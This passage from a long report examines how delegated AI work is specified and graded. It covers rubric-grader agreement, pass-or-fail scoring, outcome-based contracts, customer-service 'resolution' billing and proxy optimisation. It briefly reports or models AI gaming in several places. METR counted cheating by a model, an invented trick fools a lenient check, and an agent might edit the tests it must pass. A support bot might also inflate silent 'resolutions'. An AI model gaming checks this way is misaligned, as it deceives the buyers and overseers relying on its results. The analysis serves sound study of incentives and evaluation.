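Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both graders pass half of all criteria, we would expect them to agree half the time by chance. Agreement on 80% of the verdicts would then give a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.6.

Agreement between the two experts was 0.589. The best AI graders, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, averaged 0.605 and 0.603 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. The best AI graders agreed with an expert about as often as the other expert did, but the experts disagreed with each other a good deal. On a second measure, Akyürek and colleagues report higher agreement than was published for HealthBench, both between experts and between experts and AI graders.

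Experts also disagree when they compare whole pieces of work without a list of criteria. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to rank unlabelled pieces of work in their own field, such as a report by a person and one by a model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. These figures count a comparison as half an agreement when only one of the two graders called a tie. Graders who picked winners at random would score 50%. The automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models tend to favour their own output.

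Agreement can be much higher. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) collected 480 tasks from investment bankers, consultants and lawyers, and checked their AI grader against 747 expert verdicts. The grader matched 98.5% of them, and the published counts give a kappa of about 0.96. For *ShellBench*, a benchmark of everyday errands for AI assistants, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) found 89.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.75 on 278 verdicts.

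| Benchmark | What the graders decided | Expert with expert | AI grader with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Which piece of work is better | 71% | 66% |
| *PRBench* | Whether a finance or law answer meets a criterion | κ = 0.59 | κ = 0.54 to 0.61 |
| *ShellBench* | Whether an errand meets a criterion | not reported | κ = 0.75 |
| *APEX-Agents* | Whether a professional task meets a criterion | not reported | κ ≈ 0.96 |

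Much of the difference probably comes from the criteria. One *APEX-Agents* task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places from named files, and any careful grader can tell whether the number is right. Many *PRBench* criteria concern how well an answer applies the law to the facts or handles uncertainty, which lawyers routinely argue about. A requester can therefore raise agreement by choosing criteria that are easy to check, but those may not be the ones that matter to her.

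A grader's verdict also depends on what it can see. The models in the *RubricCraft* test had saved their workbooks as formulas without the computed results. One model had recorded the whole final payment on a bond as interest, which produced a gain of $15,825 where the reference had $825. The AI grader read the formulas, judged them correct and gave full marks. Using the same rubric on a copy with the results filled in, it found the error and gave 2.7 out of 4. Across the test, with the criteria unchanged, supplying the computed values roughly halved the number of verdicts that differed between repeated gradings with RubricCraft's rubrics, and removed about a third of the wrong passes.

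High agreement among AI graders is weaker evidence of correct grading than it looks, because the graders may share a misreading. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.76 among four AI graders from different companies on financial documents, but they acknowledge that no independent practitioner checked the verdicts.

### Pass or fail, or partial credit

Someone has to choose how to combine a grader's verdicts on the individual criteria. The weighted sums described earlier give partial credit. *ShellBench* and *APEX-Agents* instead use all-or-nothing grading, where work passes only if it meets every criterion.

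In one *ShellBench* task, an assistant must choose a restaurant that everyone in a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at. In the user's files, a saved listing shows one bistro as open, but an email confirms that it is closed for a private event that evening. A Thai restaurant has a booking available, but only at the more distant of its two branches. The assistant must also name the files that settled the budget and the timing. In 531 attempts, the assistants chose the right restaurant 522 times, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name the files properly, and they received the same grade as an attempt that chose a closed restaurant.

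The criterion is fair, since the user asked for the sources. But most people would rather have the right restaurant without the file names than the wrong restaurant with them, and all-or-nothing grading can't reflect that preference. Partial credit can, though it might also give points to an answer that recommends the closed restaurant and cites its sources.

Vidgen and colleagues defend all-or-nothing grading by arguing that their criteria, which average about four per task, are all essential, so an answer that misses one is incomplete. The best model in their test met every criterion on 24.0% of attempts and met 39.5% of the criteria on average. The first figure is more useful to someone who wants to delegate a task without checking the result. The second shows how much usable work remains in the failed attempts, and they think it can be more informative for training. All-or-nothing grading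 would make little sense for *PRBench*, whose rubrics typically have 16 or 17 criteria and include optional improvements.

Grading errors also accumulate when failing one criterion fails the whole answer. The *APEX-Agents* grader wrongly failed 4 of the 212 criteria that the experts had passed, or 1.9%. If such errors were independent, about 7% of flawless answers with four criteria would fail. But the grader made no mistakes on the 480 reference answers written by the experts, so its errors may be concentrated on messier work. *ShellBench* has a median of 7.5 criteria per task. When Koc and colleagues had its grader judge 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six passed on some runs and failed on others.

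How authors label criteria also affects scores. *ShellBench* separates correctness criteria from safety criteria, which check whether the assistant avoided a harmful or forbidden step. In the tasks chosen for publication, the safety criterion that assistants failed most often requires a plan for collecting a child from school. An answer that never mentions the child fails it, as does one that actively leaves the child stranded. Koc and colleagues found the same problem in six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group, so the safety score partly measures whether the answer was complete.

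### Why a list written in advance falls short

Royce Sadler, an education researcher, argued in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) that breaking a judgement of quality into preset criteria can distort it. An experienced marker may find an essay excellent although it does only moderately well on the listed criteria, or find another dull although it satisfies them all. Sometimes the marker has noticed a quality that nobody listed because it seldom matters. Adding it to the list helps with that essay, but a different unlisted quality may matter in the next. On this view, summing separate marks doesn't reproduce an expert's overall judgement, however carefully the marks are weighted. Gunjal and colleagues' training result is at least consistent with this, since their grader produced a better signal when it read the criteria and then gave one overall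 rating.

Shankar and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people who set up AI graders. As Hasanbeig and colleagues summarise the finding, people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria, and some criteria make sense only in relation to the outputs they have seen. This is called criteria drift. The councillor may not know that she objects to costs quoted per vehicle rather than per passenger until she reads a brief that quotes them that way.

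If requesters discover what they want by looking at examples, grading a few drafts before they finalize the rubric should improve it. Sadler's argument implies that some of the gap between the rubric and what they want will remain, because the problem is replacing a judgement with a list. Both accounts may well be true, and neither study measured how large each effect is for work that people delegate to AI systems.

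RubricCraft automates the first remedy, using differences among attempts instead of a user's grades. A difference shows that the rubric doesn't cover a choice, but not which option the requester prefers. Hasanbeig and colleagues assume that the user wants live formulas in the Total column, which would usually be right, but someone archiving the quarter's figures would want fixed values.

### What careful authoring achieves

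Experienced rubric writers can prevent many of these faults. Akyürek and colleagues required every criterion in *PRBench* to test one thing, contain all the information needed to grade it, and be clear enough that most readers would agree on the verdict. No two criteria could penalise the same mistake, and the full set had to cover every aspect of a perfect answer. The writers assigned each criterion one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, before choosing its numerical weight. A second expert reviewed and edited their work.

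An independent expert then reviewed the final rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This is much higher than the kappa of 0.589 for grading, though the two figures use different measures. Professionals seem to largely agree on what an answer should contain but still disagree on whether a given answer contains it. The review was better suited to finding bad criteria than missing ones, because the expert was judging criteria that were already written.

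One way to find missing criteria is to look at what practitioners produce. Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba Cloud, collected 1,723 real documents from 57 financial occupations in China. For each occupation, an AI system extracted the standards that appeared in at least 60% of the documents it analysed and turned them into rubric criteria. For example, brokers' research reports always have a section on risks, even though requesters don't think to ask for one. The researchers then extracted standards from other documents of the same kind and checked how many of those standards the rubrics covered.

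The benefit was larger in 27 specialised occupations, whose documents follow regulatory or in-house formats. There, these rubrics covered 99.1% of the standards, while rubrics of equal length written from the prompt alone covered 78.0%. In 30 occupations whose documents are common on the public internet, the figures were 90.7% and 89.2%, presumably because a model has read many documents such as product brochures and can guess what belongs in them. The method recovers what a profession usually does, which may differ from what a particular client wants. Professionals don't always follow the usual practice themselves, and their own documents scored an average of 73.7 out of 100 on rubrics derived from other documents of the same type.

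Another approach is to test the task before accepting it. In *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI system writes a work assignment with about 42 criteria, a second system does the assignment, and a grader lists every criterion the result didn't fully meet. The procedure then attributes each shortfall to the worker, the rubric or the task. The first versions averaged 1.66 criteria with a fault in the rubric and 0.92 with a fault in the task, such as a request that refers to information missing from the files. After three rounds of repair, both averages had fallen to zero.

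The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the procedure accepts an assignment only when it finds no more faults and discards any that still has the same fault after three rounds. AI systems also made all of these judgements. Zhu and colleagues examine only the criteria that the work failed to meet in full, so they miss criteria that are too lenient and requirements that nobody wrote down.

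Having people attempt the tasks is a stronger check. In *GDPval*, every task went through at least three human reviews and an average of five, yet the experts who later graded the work still rated about 8% of the requests as underspecified. Vidgen and colleagues had experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks do 96 of them from scratch. In 10% of those tasks, the attempts exposed a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or accompanying data that several rounds of review had missed.

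## How do outcome-contingent specifications work, and who decides that the outcome occurred?

A requester who can't list what good work contains may still be able to name a result it should produce. Under an outcome-contingent specification, payment or acceptance depends on whether that result occurs, and the provider chooses the method. This suits buyers of AI services because the provider usually runs the model on its own computers, where the buyer can't see which model produced the output or how much computation it used.

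Economists analyse such arrangements with the hidden-action model. A principal (here the buyer) hires an agent (the provider), who chooses how much effort to put in. The principal can't see the effort, only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck, so she ties the payment to the result. "Agent" in this model means the company that bears the costs and keeps the profit, not the AI system.

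### Paying by result when effort is hidden

Suppose a town pays a company to turn old printed bus timetables into database tables. A table is a success only if every departure time is right. The company can use a cheap model, which costs it 1 per timetable and succeeds 50% of the time, or a strong model, which costs 3 and succeeds 90% of the time. Under a flat fee, the company earns 2 more per timetable with the cheap model, however generous the fee. If the town instead pays $P$ for each success and nothing for a failure, the strong model is worth using when

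$$0.9P - 3 \;\ge\; 0.5P - 1$$

which means that $P$ must be at least 5. The strong model succeeds 40 percentage points more often, and those extra successes have to cover its extra cost of 2. At exactly 5 the company earns 1.5 per timetable with either model, and economists usually assume that it then does what the buyer prefers.

The town now pays 4.5 per timetable on average for work that costs the company 3. It could instead offer 2 per success, accept the cheap model and pay 1 on average. The strong model brings 0.4 more successes per timetable for 3.5 more in payments, so it's worth having only if a correct table is worth more than 8.75 to the town. If the town could see which model ran and pay just its cost, that threshold would be 5. A town that values a correct table at 7 would therefore choose the cheap model, even though the strong model's extra successes would be worth more than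 their extra cost.

This calculation assumes that failed work earns nothing and that the town can't fine the company for it, an assumption known as limited liability. The incentive depends on the difference between what the company receives for a success and for a failure, which has to be 5. With a fine of 1.5 for each failure, a payment of 3.5 for each success would be enough, and the town would pay only 3 on average. So all of the company's profit in the example comes from the absence of fines.

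### Results that both sides can see and results that somebody can prove

Economists call a result observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if a third party, such as a court, could also establish it. The councillor and a consultancy may both know that its brief on electric buses is shallow, but an arbitrator would struggle to establish this, much as the experts in *PRBench* struggled to agree on legal answers. If the contract pays for "a thorough brief", the councillor can deny that a good brief is thorough and keep it without paying, and the consultancy can demand payment for a poor one by insisting that it is thorough. The prospect of working together again may keep both sides honest. If it doesn't, they need to tie payment to something a third party can check.

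The check will sometimes be wrong, and its errors change how much the town has to pay. Suppose it passes every correct timetable but also 20% of the faulty ones. The strong model then passes 92% of the time and the cheap one 60%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 32, so the payment has to rise to 2 / 0.32, or 6.25. If the town still paid 5, the company would earn 1.6 per timetable with the strong model and 2 with the cheap one, so it would switch to the cheap one.

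A check that is too strict has a different effect:

| The town's check | Strong model passes | Cheap model passes | Payment needed per pass | Average bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 90% | 50% | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| Passes 20% of faulty tables | 92% | 60% | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Fails 20% of correct tables | 72% | 40% | 6.25 | 4.50 |

The strict check requires the same higher payment, but the town makes that payment less often, so its average bill doesn't change. The lenient check costs the town 1.25 more per timetable. This holds only if the company cares only about its average income. A company that dislikes risk would want extra pay for the chance that correct work goes unpaid.

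### Statistical contracts for generated text

The same reasoning applies to AI services that charge by the token, a unit of text. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that a provider paid by the token has a reason to send some requests to a cheaper model. For example, a hospital might pay for the most advanced model to summarize its medical notes, receive a poor summary written by a weaker one, and blame the randomness of language models. Saig et al. propose basing the payment for each response on a score from an automated evaluator.

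In their model, both sides know which AI models the provider could use and how often each would earn each score. The provider maximises its profit, payments are never negative, and the buyer wants the most expensive model. The buyer doesn't know what the models cost to run, only an upper limit, $b$, on the cost difference between the most and least expensive.

Saig and colleagues prove that the best contract for such a buyer has the same form as the best statistical test of whether a response came from the strongest model. The contract pays in proportion to the test's verdict, and the largest payment is

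$$\frac{b}{TP - FP}$$

where $TP$ is the probability that a response from the strongest model passes the test and $FP$ is the same probability for whichever weaker model is most likely to pass. In the timetable example $b$ is 2, and the formula gives 5 for the perfect check and 6.25 for the lenient one. $FP$ includes the cheap model's correct tables as well as the faulty ones that slip through, because the test is about which model did the work.

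When the evaluator gives more than two scores, a buyer who wants to keep the largest possible payment low needs the test with the smallest sum of its two error rates. If she wants to keep the average payment low instead, she needs the test with the smallest ratio of $FP$ to $TP$. In the experiments, a contract designed to keep the average payment low paid only for the very best outputs, which Saig and colleagues note may put off a risk-averse provider.

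A buyer can still use such contracts with a noisy evaluator by paying more, but the payment grows without limit as the scores of the strong and weak models become harder to tell apart. In calculations with three sizes of the CodeLlama programming model, the easier of two problem sets required the higher payment because the largest model's lead over the others was smaller there. Not knowing the exact costs raised the payment by about 15% on both sets.

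The third set of calculations used conversations that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. When payments were not allowed to fall as the score rose, the contract with the lowest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest scores, a base rate for middle scores and extra for the top scores. Saig and colleagues report that uncertainty about costs raised this maximum by 1.7%, but the payments they list, 6.16 and 6.63, differ by 7.6%.

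They acknowledge that real requests vary far more than benchmark prompts and that their cost estimates rest on rough assumptions. In practice, the hardest requirement to meet may be that the buyer knows how often each model would pass. A buyer can learn this from past results for routine work, but not for a one-off order like the councillor's brief on buses.

### Paying for a second opinion

A buyer can also combine a cheap check with a better one. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that buys code from an AI service. The company can check whether the code compiles at almost no cost, but this reveals little about its quality. It can learn much more by paying a skilled programmer to review the code. In the paper's model, the buyer announces in advance which results of the cheap check will lead to a review, and what she will pay the seller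 after each possible finding.

If the provider has only a few models to choose from, a computer can find the best such contract efficiently. With $n$ models, the buyer never needs to order reviews after more than $n - 1$ kinds of first result. With two models, for instance, it may be enough to review only code that compiles. If the provider has many options, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. It remains manageable if the second opinion is an independent repetition of the first and better results are stronger evidence of costlier effort. Garbuz and colleagues prove that neither condition is enough alone.

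They also show that the cost of checking can eliminate the buyer's gain from delegating. Suppose the work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, but the free check reveals nothing and a review costs 1. The buyer pays 1 for the work and 1 for the review, which leaves her with nothing. In the ordinary hidden-action model, by contrast, a buyer can always keep at least some fraction of what the work is worth beyond its cost.

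A buyer can save money by reviewing jobs at random instead of reviewing all of them. Suppose she now reviews every job and pays 5 for each one that passes. She could instead review one job in ten and pay 50 for a pass, or one in a hundred and pay 500. The provider would earn the same on average, and the buyer would spend less on reviews. No contract is best, because an even rarer review with an even larger payment always improves on it. In practice, nobody would sign a contract with such rare reviews and large payments. Garbuz and colleagues restore a best contract by adding either of two restrictions. The buyer may be unable to commit to a rate of review, or a review may only lower the payment. The second restriction resembles an ordinary spot check, in which the provider gets the normal price unless the inspector finds something wrong.

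### What counts as a resolved conversation

Companies now sell AI work by result most openly in customer service. Zendesk, Intercom and Salesforce all sell software that answers questions from their clients' customers, and each charges for conversations in which its AI system has "resolved" the customer's problem. None of them can see directly whether the problem has gone away, so each has had to define "resolved".

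Zendesk introduced its current definition of a billable resolution in May 2026. If the customer asks for no further help for 72 hours after the AI system's answer, a language model evaluates whether the conversation resolved the request satisfactorily. If so, the conversation is a "verified resolution" and the client pays; if not, it is "contained" and the client pays nothing. Under Zendesk's earlier rules, the AI evaluation had to confirm that the response was relevant, an easier test because a relevant answer can leave the problem unsolved.

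Intercom charges a client $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a page on Intercom's own site. The client's customer can confirm a resolution by writing something like "that helped", or Intercom can assume one because the customer left without asking for more. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period.

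Salesforce charges $2 for each resolution by its Agentforce Help Agent. The fullest definition of a resolution comes from Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive interviewed by a trade journalist for *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* (Martin). The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The conversation must also end without a request for a human, unless the final feedback is explicitly positive. If the customer stops responding, Salesforce treats the matter as resolved after two hours in a text conversation or ten minutes on the phone.

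| | Zendesk | Intercom (Sher) | Salesforce (Martin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves in silence after an answer | Client pays if a language model judges the request resolved | Client pays | Client pays |
| Waiting period | 72 hours | None fixed, but a returning customer cancels the charge | 2 hours for text, 10 minutes for voice |
| AI system passes the customer to a person | Free | Client pays if it set up the handoff as part of a procedure | Free, unless the final feedback is explicitly positive |

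These definitions are weakest when a customer leaves without saying whether the problem was solved. She may have left because the answer worked or because she gave up. Sher states that a frustrated customer who leaves without comment counts as an assumed resolution, and advises clients to set rules that pass frustrated customers to a person. Martin asked whether Salesforce would bill for someone who closed the tab and went to a competitor. Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer closes a tab and judges only what happens within the conversation. Salesforce promises in its marketing not to charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but under Raje's rules this applies only if the customer expresses unhappiness before leaving.

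Nobody seems to have independently measured how many silent exits are failures. In the comments on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one client claimed to have checked 100 real tickets under the earlier rules and found that about 30% had not in fact been resolved automatically. The client added that response times in busy seasons could exceed 72 hours, and wanted to pay only when a customer had clicked to confirm the solution. This is one company's complaint, and it predates the current grader. Paying only for confirmed solutions would also miss many successful resolutions, because many satisfied customers never click anything.

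Zendesk's language model should catch some of the failures that are missed when a customer stops replying. But it processes only the text of the conversation, so it can detect that the AI system promised a refund but not that the money arrived. Zendesk also runs the model and earns more when the model counts a conversation as resolved. In a press release on its newer pricing plans, Zendesk also says that it evaluates each outcome itself. That doesn't show that the assessments are biased, and a client who felt cheated could leave. But a client who wants an independent assessment has to pay for one, for example by having its own staff read a sample of the billed conversations.

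The companies let clients check the bill. Sher explains how to find each conversation that Intercom charged for, and Raje says that in a dispute Salesforce can supply full transcripts to show that it applied its rules correctly. An arbitrator could use these records to establish whether a customer asked for a human or wrote something negative, but not whether the customer's problem was solved. The companies have made the outcome verifiable by defining it by what customers type instead of by the result that clients want.

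### Who gets the credit

Even a result that everyone accepts may have several causes. Suppose an AI system confirms a customer's identity, collects the order number and passes the case to an employee, who solves it. Zendesk calls this an "assisted escalation" and doesn't charge for it. Intercom charges $0.99 if the client had configured the procedure to end in a handoff. Intercom used to bill only for resolutions, but it now bills for "outcomes", which it counts when its AI agent, Fin, completes the action the client configured. The wider definition is reasonable because a handoff can be what the client wanted, but it makes the charge depend less on whether the customer's problem is solved.

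Some of Intercom's more detailed rules are harder to defend. Intercom still charges for a conversation that an employee takes over or closes after Fin has answered, unless the customer had asked for more help or Fin had escalated. Sher writes that clients never pay when a customer asks for a human, but also lists an exception. If Fin responds to that request by collecting information and the customer then stops replying, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

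Fin also assesses sales prospects against criteria written by the client. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospect meets the criteria and $0.99 when it decides that the prospect doesn't. Fin therefore both does the work and decides whether the outcome occurred, and Intercom earns ten times as much when Fin decides that a prospect qualifies.

Attribution becomes much harder when the outcome is a business result such as higher sales. *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* (The Information, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had in recent months let some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as handling support conversations. This is a press report, not an OpenAI announcement, and it cites a single unnamed source, according to *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (PYMNTS, 2026). The Information's report also describes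 custom Salesforce contracts that set the price by how much the AI raises a client's revenue or cuts its costs. It quotes a warning from the payments company Stripe that a sale might result from a marketing campaign or the season, so buyer and seller could argue over who deserves credit unless the contract has explicit attribution rules.

Checking the outcome after ten minutes misses the caller whose internet connection fails again that evening. A longer wait would detect that failure, but it also gives outside causes more time to affect the outcome, as with the running costs of the councillor's buses.

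### What a test of results leaves out

A test of results doesn't check how the system achieved the result or what else happened along the way. A support system that granted every refund request would resolve many conversations and please many customers, but the company using it would discover the cost later. If the system made it hard to find the option to speak to a person, more customers would leave silently, and each of those exits might count as a success. Paying for one result can also draw effort away from work that nobody measures.

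METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had to decide how to treat such behaviour when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR regards neither figure as robust, so the ratio of roughly 24 to 1 shouldn't be taken as exact. Still, the decision about how to count cheating affected the result far more than most differences between models would.

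In the hidden-action model, cheating is another action available to the provider. Suppose the town pays 6.25 for each timetable that passes its lenient check, and the company finds a trick that costs 0.5, never produces a correct table and passes 80% of the time. The trick earns the company 4.5 per timetable, against 2.75 for honest work with the strong model. The strong model costs 2.5 more than the trick and passes only 12 percentage points more often, so the town would have to raise the payment to about 20.8 to make the strong model worthwhile again. If the trick passed as often as the strong model, no payment would be high enough, because raising it would make the trick more profitable too. The town would then need a different check. A similar weakness in a grader used for training affects what the system learns.

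### Grading the process instead

The town could instead examine how the company did the work. In Garbuz and colleagues' model, the buyer inspects results. They contrast this with work by Ezra and colleagues, in which the buyer pays to inspect the provider's actions and can refuse payment if she catches the provider breaking the agreement. The timetable example gives a rough idea of when this is worthwhile. Suppose the town can pay a fee to learn for certain which model the company used. It offers a flat 3 per timetable, inspects two jobs in three at random and pays nothing if it finds the cheap model. On average, the company then makes no more profit with the cheap model than with the strong one.

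With inspection, the town pays 3 per timetable plus two-thirds of the inspection fee. Paying by result costs 4.5 with a perfect check, so inspection is cheaper if the fee is below 2.25. With the lenient check, paying by result costs 5.75, so inspection is cheaper if the fee is below about 4.1. The comparison assumes that checking a finished timetable is free. If it isn't, inspecting the process becomes more attractive.

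Which model ran is a simple fact about the process. Grading the whole process of a long task is much harder, because somebody has to read what may be thousands of steps and know what good ones look like. The grader may also penalise a sound method it hasn't seen before, which loses one of the main advantages of delegating to a system that can find its own. Work can pass the check at every step and still reach a wrong conclusion. A provider who knows that the buyer will read the transcript also has a reason to make it look diligent.

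Grading results avoids most of this expense and allows any method that works, but it gives no partial credit and can't detect a forbidden shortcut that leaves no trace in the product. Anthropic's grader never sees the writer's reasoning, so that reasoning can't influence it, but the grader could miss such a shortcut. LangChain's grader can read the transcript and could detect that an agent had edited the tests it was supposed to pass.

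A requester can also pay by result and inspect the process only for a few prohibited acts, such as opening the file with the answers. Checking for these acts takes less work than grading the whole process, and it leaves the system free to choose among the remaining methods. However, it catches only the shortcuts that somebody thought to prohibit.

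## Could a finite specification ever be complete?

A requester can add criteria to a rubric as she finds gaps and prohibit shortcuts as she discovers them, but she may never finish the list. If she could, any fault in the work would come from the system or the grader. Economists and legal scholars have studied the same problem in contracts for decades and regard complete contracts as routinely impossible to write. Formal work on AI systems gives further reasons to doubt that the list can be completed, but also identifies conditions under which an unfinished list is good enough.

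### Complete and incomplete contracts

The ideal specification is a complete contingent contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) defines this as an enforceable agreement that specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. A state of the world is a full description of how things might turn out, including the weather, prices and what each side knows. Under such a contract, the agent always does best by doing what the principal wants.

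Real contracts are incomplete even when they look finished. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side intends the seller to have to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to have to pay for rotten peas, but the wording requires both.

Contracts are incomplete partly because nobody can foresee every situation and partly because writing terms takes effort. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances combine into more than a million possible situations. A general rule can cover many of them at once, but somebody still has to work out whether it gives the right result in each. Eventually, adding another clause takes more effort than dealing with the problems it would prevent. Longer contracts also give the parties more to dispute and a court more to get wrong.

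A third cause is that some terms would depend on facts that can't be verified, such as whether a brief is shallow. Economists call such facts non-contractible. A contract can also be incomplete by choice. Parties who expect to know more later may plan to renegotiate or leave a gap for a judge to fill. One party may also keep quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal something useful to the other side.

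### How far the comparison with AI systems holds

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each cause with a reason why designers give AI systems the wrong reward:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Counterpart in reward design |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | The designer overlooks something, and the system causes harmful side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
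| An enforcer can't verify the relevant facts | Nobody knows how to train a system on the reward they want |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party to fill gaps | The designers expect a third party to fill gaps |
| A party acts strategically | The designer hides information from the system, or the system acts to preserve its current reward |

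Unverifiable facts correspond fairly loosely to unsolved training problems. The correspondence is closer with rubric grading, because a grader has much the same job as a court. A criterion that the grader can't check from the evidence, like the restyled header in the spreadsheet task, is non-contractible in the original sense.

The comparison is weaker for the agent. A contractor has her own interests before anyone offers her a contract, and she can bargain or refuse. An AI system gets its goal from its designers, so in principle their interests don't conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that designers train the system on the reward they state, which may differ from what they want. When it does, the system and its designers have different measures of success, even if the system cannot deceive anyone or resist changes.

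Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the argument to language models. They treat a user's prompt as a proposed contract, and the model's failure to converge on the desired output as a rejection of it. This stretches the comparison too far, because a contractor's refusal shows that the offer was too low, while a failed training run may only mean that the method was poor. The comparison is more useful for thinking about the specification. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for it as contract drafters do.

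### Optimising a list that leaves something out

An incomplete rubric can improve the work at first and damage it later. Suppose the councillor's brief on electric buses has room for ten paragraphs. The system uses $a$ of them to report evidence and $b$ to apply it to the town's routes, so $a + b = 10$. The brief's value to the councillor is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so both kinds of paragraph help, but each extra one of either kind helps less than the last. Her rubric counts only the evidence paragraphs, $a$.

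| Evidence ($a$) | Town's routes ($b$) | Rubric score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The first draft has too little evidence, so following the rubric improves it until the paragraphs are evenly divided. After that, each new paragraph of evidence replaces something more valuable. By the time $a$ reaches 8, the entire gain is lost. The rubric score rises steadily throughout, so it doesn't show the turning point.

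Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent an AI system from increasing them all indefinitely. The system maximises a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. If the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level, because the system could otherwise trade what remained of it for more of a counted one.

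The final state may still be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person's utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold: the omitted attribute can fall far enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce the second condition. The first doesn't hold for the brief, because $b$ can't fall below zero and a missing analysis has zero value, not negative value. If a rubric for running the buses omitted passenger safety, safety could fall much further.

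Choosing the criteria more carefully may not help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommendation platform with four equally weighted goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. Optimizing any other pair also ends in a loss of utility.

Even a small error in the proxy can cause great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this with a constructed example. Reaching the real goal earns a large reward, but the system must then spend a very long time in a state that earns little. The proxy is correct except that it also gives one-twentieth of the large reward for remaining at a step on the way to the goal. A system that maximises its average reward under this proxy stays at that step forever. The example does not show that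 most small errors have this effect.

### Why a weaker incentive can be better

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) tries to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. In the single-task hidden-action model, such employers should pay for results. But most jobs contain several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the same limited effort, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the others.

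As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield retell it, a school may do better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to reward her for test scores, because rewarding scores would lead her to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. For illustration, suppose she will work ten hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The school can ask for five hours of each activity, for a value of 4.47. If it adds a tiny bonus for test preparation, she earns most by spending all ten hours on it, and the value falls to 3.16. A teacher who cares about problem-solving would shift less of her time, so the damage would depend on the size of the bonus.

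They also describe a result from Baker and colleagues in which a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair. The garage can easily count repairs but not honest diagnoses, so the mechanics start to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of a self-driving car may likewise need to reward speed less than they could, so that a less reliable reward for accommodating other drivers still has an effect. If there is no good measure of how well the car accommodates other drivers, it may be better to leave speed out of the reward. With GRPO, the training method described earlier, halving every score doesn't weaken the incentive, because the method divides by the standard deviation of the scores. A designer would have to change the relative weights, strengthen the penalty for moving away from the reference model, or stop training sooner.

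Another solution from economics is to sell the firm to the agent. An agent who is indifferent to risk and has enough money pays a lump sum and keeps all the profits, so she has a reason to attend to everything that affects them. For a system that tags photographs on a social network, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest adding rewards for the size of the network or its advertising revenue. This would penalise an offensive tag that nobody had thought to prohibit. But it brings back the problem of attribution, since a single tag has very little effect on a company's revenue.

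### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

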